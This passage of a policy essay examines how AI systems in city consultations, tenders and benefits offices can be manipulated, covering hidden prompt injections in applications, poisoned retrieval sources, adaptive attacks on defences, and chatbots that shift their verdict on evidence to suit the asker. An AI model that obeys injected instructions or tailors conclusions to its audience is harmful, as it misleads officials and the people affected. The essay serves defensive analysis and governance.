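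Other chatbots answer from the parties' own documents. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) describes Wahl.Chat, which retrieved passages from party programmes before Germany's 2025 election and promised neutral answers. A party programme is an authentic source for what the party promises, but the party could phrase passages to match the questions people are likely to ask the chatbot. Hiding an instruction to the chatbot in the programme would be riskier for the party, because journalists and rivals can search the file.

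### Fake and coordinated participants

Someone who wants to change the outcome of the hospital consultation could also submit replies from invented residents. Suppose 520 people oppose the market square and 480 support it. Adding 41 fake replies in support would reverse the majority. None of these replies needs to contain an instruction, and a language model can give each one a different style and story. The classifier would label them correctly, and the program would count them correctly.

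A residents' association might instead ask 41 real members to send the same letter. The members are entitled to do this, and the city should count each of them. If the city merged identical letters to stop fakes, it would count the 41 members as one person but still count every fake letter that was worded differently.

*Defending against AI Lobbyists* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) argues that detectors of AI-written text are too unreliable and would exclude citizens who use AI to express or translate their thoughts. It argues that a message should count if it reflects a real person's intention, no matter who or what helped write it. It recommends higher penalties for organisations that benefit when AI impersonates constituents.

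The city can reduce the problem by separating two tasks. The first is collecting residents' arguments. The city needs each argument only once, so 41 copies add nothing, although a fake resident could still invent a misleading story. The second is estimating how many residents support the square, which requires knowing that each reply comes from a different person. Even then, the people who choose to reply may not be typical. A randomly selected group of residents would give a better estimate, and an attacker couldn't join it by creating accounts.

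In January 2025, Tokyo's government used AI to analyse 27,915 opinions for its long-term strategy, according to *シン東京2050ブロードリスニング*, a web page on the project. The methods included Talk to the City, software that gathers and displays opinions. In *デジタル民主主義2.0に関する取組紹介*, a presentation to a Japanese government panel, Anno explains that the software can collect arguments from sources such as X and Yahoo comments. A large group of similar posts on these sites could come from many people or from one person with many accounts.

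### The cost of checking identity

In the same presentation, Anno suggests that Japan could combine the software with the smartphone version of My Number, its national identity system, to give each person one vote. This would make fake residents much harder to create. But a verified resident could still submit an injection or a text that a lobbyist wrote, so the city would still need its other safeguards.

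An identity check can also deter honest people. A nurse who works for the city might not criticise the hospital plan if the city could connect her reply to her name. The information is more sensitive when a party or candidate collects it, because it then reveals named voters' political views.

The city could reduce this risk by splitting the work between two offices. One would confirm that a person is a resident and give her a single-use code. The other would receive her reply with the code, but not her name. She would have to trust the offices not to compare records, and details in her reply could still identify her. People could also sell or lend their codes.

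Some residents have no smartphone or suitable identity document, and others can't manage an online check. If the city accepted only verified digital replies, it would count fewer fake replies but also fewer from these residents. Schneier and Sanders warn that stricter identity checks do nothing to weaken people who are already powerful, and would rather make it easier for ordinary citizens to take part. The city could let residents confirm their identity in person at a library and hand in a paper reply. It would have to pay staff to check identities and type the replies into the system accurately.

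## Who chooses the trusted sources and what law and guidance require

A city that accepts only verified digital replies to a consultation has decided whose views its AI will read. It makes a similar decision when it draws up a list of trusted sources for a tender or a benefits scheme, and whoever controls that list can change the outcome without attacking the AI system.

### Steering by omission

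Suppose the mayor wants to build the new hospital on the old market square, and an engineers' association has published a critical report on flooding there. If the list of trusted sources contains only the city's own studies, the AI never reads the association's report. The AI's summary for the council can still be accurate in every sentence, and an official who checks each citation will find no mistake.

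A list of trusted sources may harm people even if the person who writes it doesn't intend to. A benefits office might tell its AI to accept only the civil register as proof of marriage. Widows from a religious minority whose congregations kept their own marriage records would then seem to have no proof, although the rule doesn't mention them. In the tender, the city might judge experience only by its own records of past contracts. A company that had built four hospitals elsewhere would then have no record, which would favor companies that had already worked for the city.

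Counting votes among sources doesn't stop the person who controls the list from changing the result. In the earlier vote on whether a bidder had finished a hospital on time, seven sources said it had and two said it was late. If that person leaves out six of the seven, "late" wins by two to one, even though every remaining source is genuine and the program counts them correctly.

The city can measure how much a missing source matters by rerunning past cases with it:

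influence = (cases whose result changes when the source is added) ÷ (all cases rerun)

This works only for sources that someone thinks to test, and the people most likely to suggest them are those the list leaves out.

### AlgorithmWatch's tests of advice to officials

AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* looks at how officials in Germany, Switzerland and the UK use chatbots. Governments rarely release officials' prompts, so the researchers wrote the kind of prompts they expected officials to use, then varied details such as a politician's name or the source of an argument.

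In one test, a policy analyst asked a chatbot to answer two e-mails about AI regulation. One came from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left German politician, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz, a centre-right one. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The chatbot told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and told Merz's office that it favoured caution, each time with "medium confidence".

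AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the e-mails also expressed different opinions. Esken's office said it supported strong regulation, while Merz's office said it was worried about the burden on companies. The analyst had also asked the chatbot to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, so it may have responded to the stated opinions rather than the names. Either way, its verdict on the evidence changed to suit the person asking.

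In another test, the chatbot rated an argument for nuclear power on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave 0.78 when the prompt attributed the argument to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when it attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The chatbot judged it implausible that the foundation would argue this. AlgorithmWatch calls this "coherence bias" and points out that many people would draw the opposite conclusion, since an argument that persuades its usual opponents may be especially strong. An unexpected attribution can be a reason to suspect a misquotation, but the chatbot lowered its rating of the argument itself, whose content had not changed.

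These were small, preliminary tests, and similar changes to other prompts had no such effect. The two examples changed framing and attribution but didn't remove a source, so they don't show how much an omission would alter the advice. They suggest that agreeing on a list of trusted sources is only part of the problem, because the names and opinions presented with the material can also change a model's conclusions.

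A shared list of trusted sources could also produce false agreement. AlgorithmWatch warns that officials who prompt chatbots in similar ways may get similar answers and mistake them for a consensus. If every department's AI used the same list, they would all miss whatever the list left out. A minister who asked three departments for advice might then think she had three independent opinions.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. The British government released seven questions that Peter Kyle had asked ChatGPT as technology secretary, but rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious". Germany's digital ministry told AlgorithmWatch that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his official role. He had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts.

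### Who could control the list

A city could leave the list to the department that uses the AI, the company that supplies it, a court or regulator, or a public process. A rough comparison:

| Who decides | Risk of capture | Competence | Speed of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department or ministry | High if it has a stake in the decision | Knows the records and the subject | Hours or days |
| Vendor | Has commercial interests and other customers | Knows the software but not the local records | Fast if it chooses to act |
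| Court or regulator | Lower, since it rarely gains from a single decision | Knows the law but has to learn the subject | Often months |
| Public process | Organised groups can dominate it | Good at noticing what is missing | Weeks or months |

The department is the obvious choice to select trusted sources day to day, but it may also gain the most from leaving one out. Albanian prosecutors suspect officials at the agency that runs Diella of manipulating tenders. Even an honest department may trust its own files too much. Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) warns that such a system, if trained on procurement records that contain past abuses, may repeat them while appearing objective.

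A vendor can correct a fault for all its customers at once, but a city that keeps its list of trusted sources only inside a vendor's product may lose the list when the product changes. Government software can change quickly. AlgorithmWatch reports that the British government's own chatbot, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because departments could use Microsoft's Copilot. The city should keep the list in its own file, in a format that any supplier's system can read.

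Courts and regulators are better suited to settling disputes than to maintaining a list of trusted sources, because they usually act after someone complains. A public process would produce more complaints and suggestions. Takahiro Anno's campaign in Tokyo kept a public history of changes to his manifesto, and a city could record changes to its sources in the same way. A construction company could still ask its employees to propose dozens of flattering trade magazines, so the number of people who support a source should not determine whether it is listed.

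The city could have the department propose each source and give its reasons, and have an outside office approve it. Anyone could ask for an addition, and a regulator or court would decide disputes. If an intruder altered the insolvency register, the department would have to suspend it within hours, without waiting for approval. But suspension would also be the easiest way to silence a critic, so it should lapse after a fixed period, such as two weeks, unless the outside office confirms it. The department should also review the cases it decided in the meantime.

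### Publishing the list and the rules

If the city publishes its list of trusted sources, a bidder can see that the records of its best projects are missing and object before the decision. The city should also publish which proposals it refused, who proposed each source, and which source prevails when two conflict.

Publication also helps attackers. A bidder who learns that the AI reads a trade association's website can post a false story in the site's comments, and one who knows how a filter works can write text to get past it. The adaptive attacks on MELON, for example, worked better when the attackers knew the whole defence.

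But secrecy helped little there, because attackers without that knowledge still succeeded in about three-quarters of cases. The attackers in *PoisonedRAG* didn't need to see the document collection either. Secrecy is also least effective against well-connected bidders, who may know a former official or someone at the supplier.

The city can publish the parts that affect people's rights and withhold the parts that only help an attacker. Applicants need to know the sources, the eligibility rules and the weight of each criterion, but not the filter's threshold, the random tags that mark trusted fields, or the attacks the city uses for testing. In the municipal aid test, leaked internal rules received the highest harm rating, but an office that has already published its eligibility rules isn't harmed if its AI repeats them.

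For a single tender, the city could also prove that it didn't change the list after seeing who had bid. Before the deadline, it would publish a hash of the list, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. After the award, it would publish the list so that anyone could recompute the hash and compare the two codes. Attackers would not see the list in time to use it, but honest bidders could not object to an omission until after the award. A benefits office decides claims all year, so it has no comparable moment to release the list and should publish it from the start.

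### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding law, but its main security duties apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. These include AI that helps public authorities decide who qualifies for benefits, and AI that helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The high-risk class also includes AI intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote. A chatbot that recommends a political party might qualify, but a system that summarises replies about a hospital site probably would not.

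Public procurement is not on the high-risk list, so these duties would not apply to the city's AI even for a €50 million contract. EUISS recommended that a person always sign off on high-risk uses of AI in public administration, and it counted procurement among them.

A supplier can also avoid the duties if its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. The supplier of a tool that summarises aid applications might claim this exemption, even though a busy officer may decide from the summary alone. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which may include any tool that assesses an applicant's income and circumstances.

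Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers have to take measures against manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in an aid application fits the description of an input designed to make the model err. The article uses "data poisoning" only for training data, so a false web page that the system retrieves would have to count as a manipulated input to be covered. The article sets no maximum attack success rate. It also doesn't protect against an official who leaves a critic off the list of trusted sources, because the official is not an unauthorised third party.

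Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard it or stop the system. An officer could have all these abilities and still not know which documents the system could not read. The experiments on human review also make it doubtful that she would notice an attack.

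Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a rule against omitting data. An organisation that uses a high-risk system and controls its input data must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A benefits office that ignored a minority's marriage records might breach this duty.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply to the uses described here from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a benefits office can use such a system without meeting Articles 14 and 15, though other laws, such as data protection law, still apply.

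### What cybersecurity agencies advise

The most detailed official guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May. It is advice and binds nobody. Applied to the tender, some of its recommendations would have these effects:

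| Recommendation | Effect in the tender |
|---|---|
| Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | The city would not use an agent to evaluate a €50 million contract |
| Give agents the fewest privileges they need | The AI could not send e-mail while it reads bids |
| Have designers or operators decide when a person must approve | The AI could not decide that its ranking needs no review |
| Show where the key parts of an answer came from | Each claim about a bidder would have a source |
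| Log the tools used and the information retrieved | A reviewer could see what the AI read |

The agencies give the example of an organisation that lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to e-mail, contracts and financial systems. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action.

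The first recommendation would rule out many of the uses in earlier sections, but a city could argue that a system that has no tools and only drafts a ranking is not an agent. The agencies also advise that agents should consider how trustworthy their data sources are. This leaves part of that judgement to the model, though an ordinary program could make it more safely.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped write this guidance, and David C had published more specific advice on its blog in December 2025. He recommends that when a model processes text from an outsider, its privileges drop to that outsider's, much as in Biba's rule. He warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword the text, and against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He advises organisations to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the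 model's full input and output. They should pay particular attention to failed tool calls, which may come from an attacker who is still refining the attack.

In the United States, most of the new guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its staff helped write *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten tenets include temporary and revocable access, a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try, and a log that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. On 9 November 2026, it published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification of attacks and countermeasures that focuses on agents, and invited comments until 18 December.

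This work pays less attention to systems that only advise. When NIST's AI centre asked the public about agent security, it limited the inquiry to agents that can make lasting changes outside their own system. Hansen reports for MeriTalk that the inquiry excluded chatbots and retrieval systems that don't act autonomously. It therefore largely left out cases such as an AI summary that misleads a procurement officer. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among respondents that basic security practices still apply but need adapting for agents.

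Definitions of incidents can also leave out attacks. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST and two other US agencies published on 16 October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or test agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed. An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because the attacker gave the instruction. A city that recorded only control incidents would therefore miss successful injections, which it would need to record as security incidents.

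Guidance for officials is often vaguer. AlgorithmWatch found that the UK's AI Playbook tells officials to review and validate AI outputs but assumes they can tell what the AI contributed. Germany's federal guidelines let authorities decide which steps can use AI without making the result untraceable. Switzerland's AI competence network goes further and says officials must always be able to justify a decision based on generative AI, but an official could do that with good reasons drawn from an incomplete set of sources.

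### What an affected person can learn and contest

The AI Act gives applicants no general right to see the list of sources or demand an addition to it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The office has to explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but those elements may not include what the AI read. The Act requires systems for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, to log which reference database they searched, but it has no equivalent rule for benefits or courts.

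EU data protection law fills part of the gap. If an office obtained someone's personal data from another source, she can generally ask where it came from and have errors corrected. A widow could learn that a wrong income figure came from the tax authority, but not necessarily that the AI couldn't read her congregation's marriage records, because that is a fact about the list of trusted sources rather than data about her. Companies don't have these rights. Under EU procurement law, a losing bidder can ask why it lost and what advantages the winning bid had, but it may not be told about a register that the city's AI never consulted.

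National law may go further, for example by letting people inspect their case files, but this helps only if the file records the AI's sources. An office could state in each decision letter which version of the trusted source list it used, where to find it, and how to request a new decision with an additional source. A human reviewer would then have to read that source and decide the case again, since rerunning the AI might repeat the error. The office would also need to record which sources its rules blocked, because the retrieval log that the six agencies recommend shows only what the AI received.
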